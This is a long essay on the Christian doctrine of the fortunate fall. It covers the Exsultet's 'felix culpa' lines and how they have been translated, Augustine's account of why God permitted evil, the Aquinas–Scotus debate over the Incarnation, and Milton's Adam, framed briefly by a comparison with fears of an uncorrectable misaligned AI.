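# The fortunate fall and whether a creator's failures can be recovered

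## What is the fortunate fall, and where does the phrase come from?

The fortunate fall, in Latin *felix culpa* or "happy fault", is the Christian idea that Adam's sin, the first human wrongdoing, led God to bring about a greater good than the one it destroyed. Catholics sing of it every Easter. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear the opposite, that people will build an AI that goes wrong and nobody will be able to repair the harm. In both cases, a maker produces something that can pursue its own ends, and it pursues the wrong ones.

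Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters for power. A weak misaligned system may be only a nuisance. The fear of having no second attempt is about a system that is both misaligned and superintelligent.

### Eden and its sequel

The story of the fall comes from the opening chapters of Genesis, the first book of the Bible. God makes a man, Adam, and puts him in a garden in Eden, where he may eat from every tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. If he eats from that one, God warns, he will die. God then makes a woman, Eve. A serpent tells her that she will not die, but will become like God, knowing good and evil. She eats the fruit and gives some to Adam, who eats it too. They notice that they are naked, and hide. When God questions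 them, Adam blames Eve and Eve blames the serpent. God sentences the woman to pain in childbirth and the man to hard labour on poor soil, and tells Adam that he will return to the dust he came from. Then God drives them out and sets a guard on the way back. (Genesis names no apple. Later readers supplied it.)

Genesis does not call any of this a "fall", and most Jewish readers have not taken it to mean that human nature was ruined. Christians have, largely because the apostle Paul compared Adam with Christ, writing that sin and death reached everyone through Adam and that life came through Christ. The Western churches developed this into the doctrine of original sin, according to which Adam's descendants inherit a damaged condition that they cannot repair themselves.

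To mend this, God the Son becomes a human being, Jesus of Nazareth, an event called the Incarnation. The Romans crucify him, and on the third day he rises from the dead. Christians believe that God frees people from sin and opens eternal life to them through this death and resurrection, and they call this redemption, or buying back.

Redemption could simply return people to the state Adam was in before he ate the forbidden fruit. Believers in the fortunate fall think it also gives people something the innocent Adam never had, because God has become one of them.

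### The Exsultet

The phrase *felix culpa* comes from the Exsultet (or Exultet, "let them rejoice"), a long Latin proclamation for the Easter Vigil, the service on the night before Easter Sunday. A deacon, who ranks below a priest, sings it beside the paschal candle, a large candle that represents the risen Christ. *The Iconography of the Felix Culpa* (Haines, 1979) describes the medieval ceremony, in which a fire was struck from flint in the churchyard and a procession carried the new flame into the dark church.

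An eleventh-century service book from the Italian abbey of Montecassino gives directions for the ceremony, which Utz (2025) follows step by step in *Der Raum in der Rolle*. The deacon takes the text from the altar and quietly asks his brothers to pray for him. He climbs to the pulpit and calls out "Lumen Christi" ("light of Christ") three times, while an assistant lights the great candle. Then he sings for about twenty minutes. Afterwards the flame passes to every other light in the building, because the monks have had to put out all the earlier fires.

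Roughly the first fifth of the text, by the count of Strittmatter, in *Exsultet Iam Angelica Turba*, is a summons to angels, earth and Church to rejoice. The deacon then praises the night itself, as the night on which Israel escaped from Egypt and on which Christ rose. Gassner (1947), in *The Exsultet*, finds seven such declarations in this part. After the fifth, which tells how Christ burst the bonds of death, the deacon breaks off into a string of exclamations before he goes on to the sixth. He marvels that God gave up a son to ransom a slave. Then he turns to Adam:

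*O certe necessarium Adae peccatum, quod Christi morte deletum est!*

The English version that Catholics now use, which Adoremus' *Playfully Serious and Seriously Playful* (2021) reproduces, has "O truly necessary sin of Adam, destroyed completely by the Death of Christ!" The next line is the famous one:

*O felix culpa, quae talem ac tantum meruit habere Redemptorem!*

Or, in the same translation, "O happy fault that earned so great, so glorious a Redeemer!"

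The deacon sings that the sin was necessary and the fault happy, and each time he gives Christ as the reason. He does not sing that people are better off than Adam was in the garden, so neither line contains the full doctrine. That comparison is an inference from the two lines, though a natural one, since it would be odd to call a loss happy if the remedy only restored what was lost.

### Three awkward words

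How much the deacon is claiming depends on three Latin words, and translators have disagreed about all of them.

*The Exsultet, The Happy Fault, and the Queen of Heaven* (Keim, 2024) gives "happy", "fortunate" and "fruitful" as possible meanings of *felix*. "Happy" here has the older sense of "lucky", as in "a happy accident". It does not mean that Adam was cheerful about his sin or that the congregation should be cheerful about theirs. "Fruitful" also fits, because the phrase is about what came of the fault.

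*Necessarium* is harder to interpret. Keim calls the idea of a necessary sin highly problematic in strict theology and reports that some scholars deny that the word means "necessary" here. The only alternative he finds plausible is "unavoidable". Lohfink (1999), in *Die deutsche Übersetzung des Exsultet*, allows another, "useful", which Balthasar Fischer had shown to be possible in late Latin. Strittmatter seems to have read the line similarly, because his paraphrase calls Adam's sin "profitable".

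If Adam's sin was useful, God drew a benefit from it but might have conferred the same benefit without it. If it was necessary, there would have been no such Redeemer without it. If it was unavoidable, Adam could not have helped it, and it is hard to see why the next line calls it a fault. The second half of the line also counts against "unavoidable". There the deacon cites the death of Christ in support, which bears on what the sin led to but has no obvious bearing on whether Adam could have refused the fruit. The Latin does not settle whether "useful" or "necessary" is meant.

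The translators of the official German missal of 1975 avoided the problem by writing *heilbringend*, "bringing salvation", and adding a phrase of their own saying that the sin became a blessing for us. Lohfink thinks this makes the line harmless. He reads the line's author as daring to call the most senseless thing in the world necessary because its remedy was so extraordinary, and he thinks a translation should keep the shock. His own version uses *nötig*, "needed".

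The third word is *meruit*. The English missal has the fault "earn" its Redeemer, Keim has it "deserve" him, and Gassner makes it "worthy of" him. The idea that a sin should earn anything from God sounds scandalous. Lohfink answers that the verb always has some overtone of causing, or at least of a real connection, but that courtly usage could weaken it. The verb appears again in the next line, where the night alone "deserved" to know the hour of the resurrection. A night cannot deserve anything in the ordinary sense, so at least there the verb must be weak. Lohfink firmly rejects the proposal to remove the idea of merit on doctrinal grounds, because nobody should look for a theory of merit in a deliberate paradox.

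That seems right for the other two words as well, since someone singing in celebration isn't making an argument. But later theologians did argue from the lines, and it mattered a good deal to them whether the sin was necessary or merely useful.

### Date and author

Nobody knows who wrote the Exsultet, a praise of the Easter candle. Such praises were common in the late fourth century, and clerics were free to compose their own. In 384 Praesidius, a deacon of Piacenza, asked for help with one. Strittmatter cites the letter refusing him, which may be by Jerome, the translator of the Bible into Latin. Gassner accepts Jerome as the writer, dates the exchange a few years earlier, and says Jerome refused because he thought it an abuse for mere deacons to perform the praise while bishops and priests stood silent. Augustine, the North African bishop, wrote a candle praise in verse and quoted three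 lines of it in his *City of God*. Only nine of these compositions survive complete, and the Exsultet is among the oldest.

Estimates of the *Exultet*'s date run from the fourth century to the seventh. Charlton Walker, in the Catholic Encyclopedia's article (1909), argued from the regular rhythm of the prose that it could be as early as the fifth century and was no later than the seventh. Gassner gives a similar range for the whole but traces parts of it to the fourth. Strittmatter reports an argument for the fifth century, also based on rhythm, and says that some scholars prefer the late fourth. According to the *Oxford Dictionary of Late Antiquity* entry reprinted in St Michael's Mount Dinham's *Earliest surviving Easter praeconium*, the text probably came into use in the seventh century.

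Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because a text can be written long before it comes into general use. The surviving manuscripts are too late to confirm the earlier dates. Walker lists the seventh-century Bobbio Missal as the oldest copy, followed by two other books from Gaul that he dates to the eighth century. Utz identifies one of those two, the Missale Gothicum, as the first written record and dates it to about 700. Anyone who favours a fourth-century date therefore has to argue from style, since the earliest copies were made some three hundred years later.

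Those who do so usually have Ambrose in mind, the bishop of Milan who died in 397. The best evidence is a sentence just before the exclamations, to the effect that it would have done us no good to be born if we had not been redeemed. It matches a sentence in Ambrose's commentary on Luke almost word for word. Strittmatter reports that such parallels convinced or nearly convinced the scholars Capelle and Pinell, while Fischer and Huglo thought the style not good enough for Ambrose. Neither argument is very strong, because an admirer could have borrowed the sentence and a good writer can sometimes write badly. Strittmatter concludes only that the author knew Ambrose's works intimately, had the same rhetorical training and worked in northern Italy or Gaul, and that the debate will probably never end.

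Some writers once attributed the text to Augustine instead. Gassner traces this attribution partly to a series of similar exclamations in Augustine's sermons on the Gospel of John, but these are weak evidence that he wrote it.

The text spread from Gaul. Alcuin, the English scholar at Charlemagne's court, placed it at the start of his supplement to a mass book that the pope had sent, and it eventually replaced the older candle prayer even in Rome.

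### Churches that left the lines out

Some who sang the Exsultet left out these two lines. Keim quotes the medievalist Barbara Newman, who found the idea contested from early on, with Augustine ambivalent and other church fathers opposed or silent. The lines do not appear in the Romano-German Pontifical, an influential tenth-century book of services. Hugh, the abbot of Cluny who died in 1109, removed them from his monks' Easter rite, and Cluny was the head of a large family of monasteries.

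Keim adds the case of a late fourteenth-century manuscript from Lübeck. Its scribe left out exactly the two sentences about Adam, between the ransomed slave and the blessed night. So clean a gap looks like a deliberate cut rather than a skipped line, though the scribe may have been following a copy that already omitted them.

The absence of the happy fault does not always indicate disapproval, though. The old south Italian text, which Utz (2025) prints beside the Roman one in *Exultet in Material und Raum*, also lacks it. But after the opening summons that text is a different composition, with a great deal about the chastity of bees and nothing about Adam, so there was nothing to cut. The Romano-German Pontifical is harder to judge. Hugh's is the clearest case of a churchman who had the lines in front of him and removed them.

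He probably feared that a monk who heard every year that the worst of all sins was necessary and happy might conclude the same about his own sins. Modern revisers have been uneasy too. The Book of Common Prayer of the American Episcopal Church and the *Lutheran Service Book* omit both lines, going straight from the gift of the Son to the holiness of the night, as in Lübeck. The Roman rite has kept them.

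### The apple and the queen

Outside the liturgy, the idea could be put bluntly and cheerfully, as in "Adam lay ybounden", an anonymous English poem of the early fifteenth century. It survives in a single small manuscript, British Library Sloane 2593, alongside some much less pious verse. Keim prints it in full, and its argument takes only eight lines. Adam lay in bonds for four thousand winters and did not think it too long, all for an apple, as clerks find written in their book. If he had not taken the apple, Our Lady would never have become queen of heaven. The poet concludes, "Blessed be the time that apple taken was", and so we may sing *Deo gratias*, thanks be to God.

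The four thousand winters are the medieval estimate of the time between Adam and Christ. Adam was thought to have spent them among the dead, waiting for release. The poet dismisses this hardship in half a line.

The poem is also clearer than the Exsultet on the point that troubled the translators. The line "had not the apple taken been" plainly makes the theft a condition of there being a queen, and the theft is therefore to be blessed. The good that results is now the coronation of the Redeemer's mother rather than the Redeemer himself. Keim takes the coronation to stand for everything that followed Good Friday, and points out that it came second to last in the York mystery plays, a cycle that ran through sacred history, just before the Day of Judgment. Several composers have since set the poem to music, and choirs sing it in Advent.

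The poet gives thanks for what came of the apple without explaining why God let Adam take it. Such an explanation would be a theodicy, an account of God's actual reason for permitting evil. (Philosophers call the more modest attempt to give a reason God might have had a "defence".) Here the theodicy would be that God permitted the fall for the sake of the redemption. Augustine wrote that God would rather bring good out of evil than allow no evil at all, and he did so before the oldest surviving copy of the Exsultet was made. Aquinas later quoted the happy fault in his *Summa*, and Milton gave his Adam a speech in the same spirit.

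## Why did Augustine think a good creator could permit a fall?

Augustine argued for the idea of *felix culpa*, though he did not coin the phrase. Christians believe that God made everything, is perfectly good and can do whatever he wants. He could therefore have stopped Adam, but he didn't. In the *Enchiridion*, a short guide to Christian belief from the early 420s, Augustine tried to explain why a good God might hold back.

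### The argument in steps

Augustine did not number his premises, and he scattered them over several chapters. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. God is almighty, so he could have prevented any evil he did not wish to permit.
2. God is supremely good, and a supremely good being would permit evil only if he could bring good out of it.
3. God can bring good out of evil, because no creature's will can defeat his.
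4. God judged it better to bring good out of evil than to permit no evil at all.
5. Therefore God did well to permit the evil there is, including Adam's sin, although the evil itself is not good.

The first premise comes from chapter 96, where Augustine writes that God can refuse to permit a thing as easily as he can bring one about. He thinks that denying this endangers the creed's opening line, where Christians profess belief in God the Father Almighty. The conclusion comes from the same chapter.

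The second premise is in chapter 11, and Augustine repeats it in chapter 100. (Readers of J. F. Shaw's older translation may stumble there, since Shaw has a good being not permitting evil "only that" he can turn it to good. This is an old way of saying "unless".)

The third premise also comes from chapter 100. Adam did something God did not want, but Augustine insists that God permitted it willingly and used Adam's rebellious will to carry out a divine purpose. The fourth premise is a single sentence in chapter 27.

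Augustine's second premise implies that a perfectly good God would have prevented Adam's sin if he had been unable to bring good out of it. A man who leaves a pan on the stove, burns down his kitchen and gets a better one from the insurance company has been lucky, but the new kitchen does not show that he was right to leave the pan on. Augustine's God does not depend on luck. In *City of God*, Augustine says that Adam's sin could not make God change his plans, because God had already foreseen both the sin and the good that would come of it.

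Still, being able to repair something is not a reason to let it break, just as a surgeon who can set any bone has no reason to let people fall. Augustine needs his fourth premise to supply a reason, but he supports it the least. In chapter 96 he argues that if it were not good for evil to exist, an almighty and good God would not have permitted it. But only someone who already believes in such a God can accept this argument, and even a believer learns only that God has a good reason, not what that reason is.

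### Good for whom?

Augustine's chief example of God using a bad will is the crucifixion. The people who wanted Christ dead acted out of malice, and God redeemed the world through what they did, but this does not excuse them. In chapter 101, Augustine imagines that God has decided to let a man die. The man's good son wants him to live, and his bad son wants him dead. The bad son wants what God wants, but the good son pleases God more. Augustine would not have supported a monk at Cluny who concluded that his sins must be all right because God would make use of them.

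A gentler example appears in *On Rebuke and Grace*, which Augustine wrote for the monks of Hadrumetum, in North Africa, in 426 or 427. The apostle Peter boasted that he would die for Christ, then denied knowing him three times. Peter wept, and came back humbler about his own strength. Augustine says that the episode did Peter a great deal of good, and that God also brings good out of the sins of everyone he means to save.

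Augustine does not think God means to save everyone. In the *Enchiridion*, he says that most people are not saved. In his view, God brings good out of sin both by saving some sinners and by condemning the rest, because just punishment is good. He also holds that God could justly have abandoned the whole human race, as God abandoned the angels who rebelled. He writes that whichever way Adam chose, God's will would have been done, either by Adam or at least in how God dealt with him.

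This makes the second premise weaker than it first appears. A God who punished everybody and rescued nobody would still have brought good out of evil in Augustine's sense. The fall is fortunate for some people only because God also wanted to be merciful, and Augustine treats that mercy as a free decision nobody had a right to expect. He is defending how God governs the world as a whole, and the whole can go well even if a great many of its members are lost.

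In Chapter 11, Augustine also says that evil in its proper place makes people appreciate the good more by comparison. Perhaps it does, but this is easy to confuse with his main argument. It doesn't depend on God's power to repair evil, because the comparison would work just as well if God never repaired it.

### Evil as an absence

If God made everything that exists, it seems that he must have made evil too. The Manichaeans, to whom Augustine belonged as a young man, avoided this conclusion by teaching that evil is an independent power opposed to the good. Augustine later argued that evil is a privation, the lack of a good, and not a thing that God made.

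Augustine compares vices to wounds. When a doctor heals a wound, it stops existing rather than moving somewhere else, because it was only a defect in healthy flesh. Vices are defects of the soul in the same way. Augustine concludes that everything is good in so far as it exists, and that nothing can be wholly evil, since a thing that lost all its goodness would no longer exist. An evil man is good because he is a man and evil because he is wicked. Augustine admits that this sounds absurd and breaks the logicians' rule that a single thing cannot have contrary qualities, but he thinks he cannot avoid the conclusion.

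God made his creatures good, but not unchangeably good as he is. According to chapter 23, evil, as a lack of good, began when changeable wills turned away from the unchangeable good, first among the angels and then among human beings. In *City of God*, Augustine says that the evil was caused by this defection from good, not by the good itself.

This explains how evil can exist without God having made it, but it does not show that the creature is to blame. A roofer who leaves out tiles is to blame for the leak, even though he only failed to add something. Augustine therefore has to show that God left out nothing Adam needed, which he tries to do in *On Rebuke and Grace*. He argues that Adam could not stay good by willpower alone, so God gave him help. Augustine compares this help to food, which people need to live but which will not keep a man alive if he is determined to die. The help likewise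 enabled Adam to stay good if he wanted to, but did not make him want to. Augustine concedes that without this help, the fall would not have been Adam's own fault.

Comparing sin to illness raises a difficulty, because people do not usually blame patients for being ill. Jesse Couenhoven gives two replies in his 2013 book *Stricken by Sin, Cured by Christ*, according to a review by Drever. The first is that sin damages a person's relationship with God and other people, whereas disease damages one part of the person. The second is that an illness such as dementia can leave no working self to hold responsible, whereas sin deforms a self that was working properly before. Drever is not entirely satisfied, because the sinner in Augustine's late writings can look very much like someone with diminished capacity.

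Drever's worry applies mainly to Adam's descendants, who inherit the damage. Adam was in perfect health, which makes his fall odder. Willows (2014), in *Augustine, the Origin of Evil and the Mystery of Free Will*, treats this as a further problem of evil that an appeal to free will does not easily solve. Augustine held that the first sin has no explanation because it is an instance of evil. Willows finds problems with that answer and tries to build a better one on the view that free will itself is mysterious. Augustine's answer does at least fit his theory that evil is a lack, since a full explanation of a lack would involve something positive, which God would also have made.

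### The two freedoms

Augustine thinks the redeemed will have a better kind of freedom than Adam had in the garden. Adam was able not to sin (*posse non peccare*), whereas the redeemed in heaven will not be able to sin (*non posse peccare*). In *On Rebuke and Grace*, Augustine adds that Adam was also able not to die and able not to forsake the good, while the redeemed will be unable to do either.

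Augustine counts the inability to sin as freedom, even though a person who cannot sin has one option fewer. In the last chapter of *City of God*, he replies that God cannot sin, and nobody concludes that God is not free. He adds in the *Enchiridion* that people want to be happy and cannot want to be miserable, yet no one thinks their wills are less free for it. He regards the ability to sin as a liability rather than a part of freedom, much as the ability to fall ill is no part of being healthy.

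The redeemed are therefore better off than Adam was when God made him. But God did not intend Adam to stay as he was. Augustine says that if Adam had chosen to remain good, he would have received the same inability to fall, and the certain knowledge that he had it, without ever experiencing death or unhappiness. The angels who stayed loyal did receive it. The redeemed therefore gain the same freedom Adam could have had, but only after much more suffering.

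The redeemed receive the second freedom as a gift, while Adam would have earned it as a reward. They also have a rescue to be grateful for, which an Adam who had never fallen would not have had. Augustine says that the heavenly city will have no greater joy than celebrating the grace of Christ, whose blood redeemed it. Its citizens therefore have to remember that they were once miserable, but they will remember it without pain, as a physician can know a disease he has never had. Their joy at being redeemed is as near as Augustine comes in these passages to the deacon's joy over the happy fault.

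### Why not give the better freedom at the start?

If a will that cannot sin is freer and happier than one that can, God could apparently have given people such a will from the start. Augustine accepts this in his treatise *On Continence*, where he says that God had the power to make a man who was unable to sin, but chose not to.

Augustine's first reply is that merit should come before reward. A creature who could sin but refrains deserves to be made unable to sin, and God wanted people to have the chance to earn that reward.

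Augustine's second reply, in chapter 105 of the *Enchiridion*, is that God gave the two freedoms in sequence to show how good a rational being is that can refrain from sin, and how much better one is that cannot sin at all. He gave the monks of Hadrumetum a slightly different version, in which God arranged the lives of angels and men to show first what their free will could do, and then what his grace and justice could do. On this account, a fall teaches creatures what happens to them when they rely on themselves.

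Neither reply is fully convincing. Adam's sin put an end to earning the second freedom, and Augustine says that God gives the redeemed freely what would have been Adam's wages. If God can give it freely to them, it is hard to see why he could not have given it freely to Adam. Augustine even describes one human being, Christ, who had it from the start. In *On Rebuke and Grace*, he writes that God the Son took on human nature in such a way that no evil will could ever arise in it, and that no earlier good works had merited this. Augustine would no doubt answer that Christ is a unique case, but even one case is enough to show that a human being need not first be able to sin in order to be good and free.

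Augustine can still say that it was good for creatures to have the chance to earn their happiness, and that the lesson was worth teaching. These are claims about value, and to defend them he would have to weigh those goods against the harm, which includes the loss of everyone who is never saved. Later versions of the argument include this comparison explicitly.

### Did he give up the free-will defence?

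When philosophers say that God permits evil for the sake of freedom, they usually mean that he cannot both give creatures real freedom and guarantee that they will never misuse it, and that he accepts the risk because freedom is worth having. Augustine has a reputation as the great early champion of this argument, known as the free-will defence. *Free Will and Theodicy in Augustine*, which appeared online in 2008, takes his account of evil to rest on free will but objects that what he says about free will is too weak to support it.

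Couenhoven (2007), in *Augustine's rejection of the free-will defence*, argues that Augustine became the defence's greatest critic, despite his reputation as its proponent. In Couenhoven's view, Augustine grew dissatisfied with the defence early in his career, and his thinking about sin and grace eventually led him to reject it altogether. Augustine argued instead that the first sin had only a "deficient" cause, a failure with nothing positive behind it, and that God permitted it for the sake of a greater good. Couenhoven calls the second idea a version of the *felix culpa* approach, a label he borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga.

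Couenhoven reads Augustine as a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have willed otherwise. Drever explains that, on this reading, compulsion from outside removes responsibility but necessity from within does not. People own their actions when they act from their own desires, whether or not they chose those desires.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was new in the late works. Rogers (2004), in *Augustine's Compatibilism*, argues that Augustine was a compatibilist from his earliest book on freedom to his last, and that he applied this view to Adam both before and after the fall. *Free to Say No* instead describes a change from an early work, where Augustine calls an act voluntary when the person is free to do it or not, to the late *Retractations*, where he counts any act done with the will, even one the person could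 not avoid. Davenport (2007), in *Augustine on Liberty of the Higher-Order Will*, resists the compatibilist reading. He agrees that for Augustine people can be responsible for a desire they cannot now escape, but only because that responsibility comes at least partly from an earlier choice, among real alternatives, about what kind of will to have.

When the late Augustine discusses Adam's guilt, he still writes as though Adam could have persevered and was at fault for not doing so. Free will explains much less about why God permitted the sin. The free-will defence assumes that God cannot guarantee that free creatures will stay good, and Augustine keeps denying this. In chapter 98 of the *Enchiridion*, he calls it foolish to say that God cannot turn evil wills to the good whenever he likes. He tells the monks that when Christ prayed for Peter's faith not to fail, he was asking for Peter to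 have a will that was both free and invincible. God could have given Adam a will like that. Couenhoven therefore seems right about why God permitted the sin, even if Davenport turns out to be right about Adam's guilt.

As Rogers points out, this view exposes Augustine to the charge of making God the ultimate cause of sin. He comes close to doing so in *City of God*, where he suggests that the angels who fell may have received less grace than those who stood, or that all may have begun equal and God then gave more help to those who stood. Augustine would say that the fallen angels had enough help to stay good if they had wanted to, but they might reply that the others got more.

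## Did the greater good depend on the fall?

On Augustine's account, people did not need the fall to gain the better freedom, since Adam could have had it by obeying. If the fall brought them anything they would otherwise have lacked, it was Christ. Whether the greater good required the fall therefore depends largely on whether God would have become a human being if Adam had obeyed.

### Three claims in one phrase

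Someone who calls the fall fortunate might mean only that something good came of it. They might mean that people are now better off than they would have been if Adam had never sinned. Or they might mean that God could not have given people this good in any other way.

Echavarría (2023), in *O Felix Culpa!*, borrows an example from a colleague that helps distinguish these claims. A woman breaks her leg and marries a doctor she meets because of it. Something good came of the break, but it is harder to say whether she is better off than she would have been without it, because she might have met someone nicer. The marriage also didn't require the break, since she could have met the same doctor at a party.

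It also matters whether the claim is about what could have happened or what would have happened. Suppose a man's brother lives abroad and flies home only when somebody is in hospital. The brother could have come in any week of the year, but he would not have come without the appendicitis, and the patient may reasonably be glad of it. (He may also wonder about his brother.)

Redemption obviously depended on the fall, since God cannot redeem people who have nothing to be redeemed from. But Echavarría points out that the deacon sings of a Redeemer and not just of redemption, which suggests that the fall also had something to do with whether God became man at all.

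### Could have, but would not have

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican, asks in the third part of his *Summa Theologiae* (translated in New Advent's *The fitness of the Incarnation*) whether God would have become incarnate if nobody had sinned. He thinks it fits scripture better to say that without sin there would have been no Incarnation. He reasons that people can learn only from scripture what God freely chooses to give creatures beyond what he owes them, and that scripture everywhere gives Adam's sin as the reason for the Incarnation. He adds that God could have become incarnate even without sin.

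Aquinas holds that God could have become man without a fall. In the preceding article, he argues that God could also have repaired the damage of the fall without becoming man. He says a thing can be called necessary either because an end can't be reached without it, as food is necessary for life, or because it helps us reach the end better, as a horse is necessary for a journey. He thinks the Incarnation was necessary in the second sense.

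Aquinas's opponents had a good argument that the Incarnation did much more than remove sin. It also strengthened people's hope and gave them an example to follow, which would seem worth having in Eden too. Aquinas replies that all these benefits are remedies for sin. He says unfallen people would have received whatever wisdom and righteousness they needed directly from God, and that God came in a body because people had turned away from God to bodily things.

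Aquinas quotes the happy fault in answer to a subtler objection. According to this objection, human nature must be capable of union with God, since in Christ God united it with himself. Sin cannot have made human nature any more capable of this, and God would not have withheld a good that people were capable of receiving, so he would have united human nature with himself even if they had never sinned. Aquinas answers that people have natural capacities, which God always fulfils, and a capacity to be raised to whatever God's power can raise them to, which he need not fulfil. (If he had to, he could do nothing except what he has done.) God was therefore free to raise human nature higher after the sin than before it. Aquinas writes that God allows evils in order to bring a greater good from them, and he cites Paul on grace abounding where sin abounded, and then the deacon's line.

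Aquinas believes, then, that people received something greater after the fall and probably would not have received it otherwise, but he does not believe the fall was necessary for this. According to *On Thomas Aquinas's Rejection of an 'Incarnation Anyway'*, he took a consistent view of the question in two other works.

The argument from scripture is not very strong. A man who says he came to town to see the dentist might still have come for the market if his teeth had been fine. Bonaventure, a Franciscan contemporary of Aquinas, was even more cautious. In a remark that Catholic Treasury Network reproduces, he says that both opinions are Catholic and that only the one who became flesh knows which is better.

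### Incarnation anyway

The opposite opinion is usually associated with John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, though others held it before him. Garrigou-Lagrange, in *Christ the Saviour*, names Alexander of Hales and Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, among them.

Scotus starts from how a sensible person plans, in a passage that Missio Dei's *Why Did God Become Man* quotes at length. Such a person settles on an end first, then on whatever is nearest to that end, and then on things further off. God plans in the most orderly way possible. His end is his own goodness, and no creature is closer to it than the human soul of Christ, for which he intends the greatest glory. So God willed Christ's glory before anyone else's, and everyone's glory before he took any account of sin. God decides everything at once, and "before" here means that some parts of the decision are the reason for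 others.

Scotus adds that the highest good in creation is unlikely to have come about merely because of a lesser good, such as the rescue of Adam. He also finds it absurd to think that God chose Adam for glory, foresaw that he would fall, and only then thought of Christ. He concludes that God chose nobody just because he foresaw somebody else's sin, "lest anyone have reason to rejoice over the fall of another".

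The deacon beside the candle seems to be doing that. But *The Christology of John Duns Scotus* (2025) quotes another passage, in which Scotus says that God foresaw the union with human nature "even if no one had fallen", though Christ would not have come to suffer and redeem unless someone had sinned. Without sin, he would have come straight into glory. A follower of Scotus can therefore still thank the fault for a Redeemer, which is the word the deacon uses, but not for the Incarnation.

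To call the fall fortunate is to say that it left people better off than they would have been if Adam had not sinned. If God would have become man in either case, the greatest good in the story doesn't count as a gain from the fall. The believer then has to find the gain in the cross and in the love that God showed there, although God went to the cross to deal with damage that would not have existed without the fall. Echavarría goes further and says that if God would have become man whatever happened, nobody has reason to be happy about any particular event on that account, and he is right as far as the Incarnation goes.

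Scotus's argument is persuasive if God wanted the Incarnation for its own sake, but Aquinas would say that nobody can know this unless God reveals it. Scotus says he is not trying to settle the matter dogmatically. Most Dominicans followed Aquinas and most Franciscans followed Scotus, and Missio Dei reports that Scotus had more or less won by the eighteenth century. But the Theopolis Institute quotes a later writer who found Catholic theologians still arguing about it, sometimes with "excessive heat and vigor".

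### Adam hears the news

Milton, in *Paradise Lost*, lets Adam consider the matter for himself. In the last book of the poem, the archangel Michael tells him what will happen after he leaves the garden, down to Christ's death, resurrection and final return, when the whole earth will be a paradise and a "far happier place" than Eden. Adam is overjoyed. He calls this more wonderful than the creation of light, and then he hesitates:

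*full of doubt I stand,*
*Whether I should repent me now of sin*

He says the alternative is to rejoice much more, because much more good will come of it, with more glory for God and more goodwill from God to men.

Adam does not have to choose, because people can be ashamed of what they did and glad of the result, especially if they did not foresee it. But Michael does not tell him this. Adam goes straight on to ask what will become of Christ's followers after Christ returns to heaven, and Michael answers that question instead.

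Michael's promise also does not show that the fall left people better off, because he compares the renewed earth with Eden as Adam knows it rather than with the future that obedience might have brought. Earlier in the poem, another angel, Raphael, tells Adam that if he and Eve remain obedient, their bodies may in time turn wholly to spirit, and they may live in heaven or in Eden as they please.

Arthur Lovejoy, a historian of ideas, placed Adam's speech in a long tradition in his 1937 essay *Milton and the Paradox of the Fortunate Fall*. According to Ficek (1959), Lovejoy cited Ambrose, Augustine, Pope Leo the Great, Wyclif, Francis de Sales, the poet Du Bartas, and missals spanning at least ten centuries to show that the idea of a fortunate fall was old and orthodox.

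A list like this shows that Milton was not eccentric, but it doesn't show that everyone on it believed the same thing. In a passage that a reader posted on Hypothesis (2021), the Milton scholar Dennis Danielson quotes Lovejoy's definition of the paradox, which is that without the sin "the Incarnation and Redemption could never have occurred". Aquinas quotes the happy fault with approval, but by that definition he does not believe in the fortunate fall, because he thinks that the Incarnation could have occurred without the sin. His view is much closer to the claim that it would not have occurred.

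John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, comes closer to the strong version. In his sermon *God's Love to Fallen Man*, which CCEL prints, he says that through Adam's fall mankind gained a capacity to be holier and happier on earth, and happier in heaven, than would otherwise have been possible. This leaves room for people who never use that capacity. Wesley found it very strange that so little had been published on the subject, though Lovejoy later documented earlier writers who had discussed it.

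### What did God know, and what did he risk?

Aquinas and Scotus disagree about what God would have done if Adam had not sinned. Theologians also disagree about whether God let Adam sin for the sake of the Incarnation, and the terms for the two positions come from the Latin *lapsus*, a fall. On a supralapsarian reading, God first willed the Incarnation and permitted the fall to bring it about. On an infralapsarian reading, God willed the Incarnation in response to the fall. Here too, "first" refers to the order of God's reasons, not time. Some writers also call Scotus's view supralapsarian because he puts the Incarnation ahead of the fall, but he does not think that God permitted the fall for the sake of the Incarnation.

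Echavarría divides each kind of reading into two. On the deterministic supralapsarian reading, God decides everything that happens, including what people choose. He wants the Incarnation and needs a sin for it, so he either causes Adam to sin or withholds help, knowing that Adam will sin without it. God foreknows the sin because he has decided it, and he risks nothing. Augustine came near this view when he suggested that the fallen angels may have received less grace than the others.

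The second supralapsarian reading is Molinist, after Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit who wanted to combine God's complete control of history with human freedom to choose otherwise. Molina credited God with "middle knowledge", the knowledge of what any possible free creature would freely do in any possible situation. God might know, for example, that Adam would eat the fruit if Eve offered it but refuse it from the serpent. God does not make such things true, but he knows them before he decides to create anything, and then chooses which situation to create.

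A Molinist God therefore foreknows the sin with certainty, although Adam commits it freely. God controls Adam's circumstances but not what Adam would do in them. If Adam would eat the fruit in every possible garden, God cannot create one in which Adam freely refuses it. God still takes no risk, because he knows how everything will turn out before he begins. Critics ask what could make it true that a person who does not yet exist, and may never, would freely do one thing and not another. Echavarría calls this probably the main worry about middle knowledge.

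On both supralapsarian readings, either God could not have brought about the Incarnation without a sin, or he permitted the sin for nothing. Echavarría considers several reasons why God might have needed the sin. One is that it was the simplest route, but an almighty being doesn't need the simplest route. Another is that the contrast between good and evil makes the world more beautiful, as shadows do in a painting, but then evil contributes something of its own, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is only a lack of good. The most promising suggestion is that only a God who became man could atone for sin.

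Even if that is true, it does not establish what a supralapsarian has to show, which is that God could have had no other reason to become man. If only a fire engine can put out a fire, it does not follow that only a fire can bring out the fire engine. Alvin Plantinga, whose theodicy Echavarría classes as Molinist, treats the Incarnation and the atonement as inseparable, and Echavarría objects that he gives no reason for doing so.

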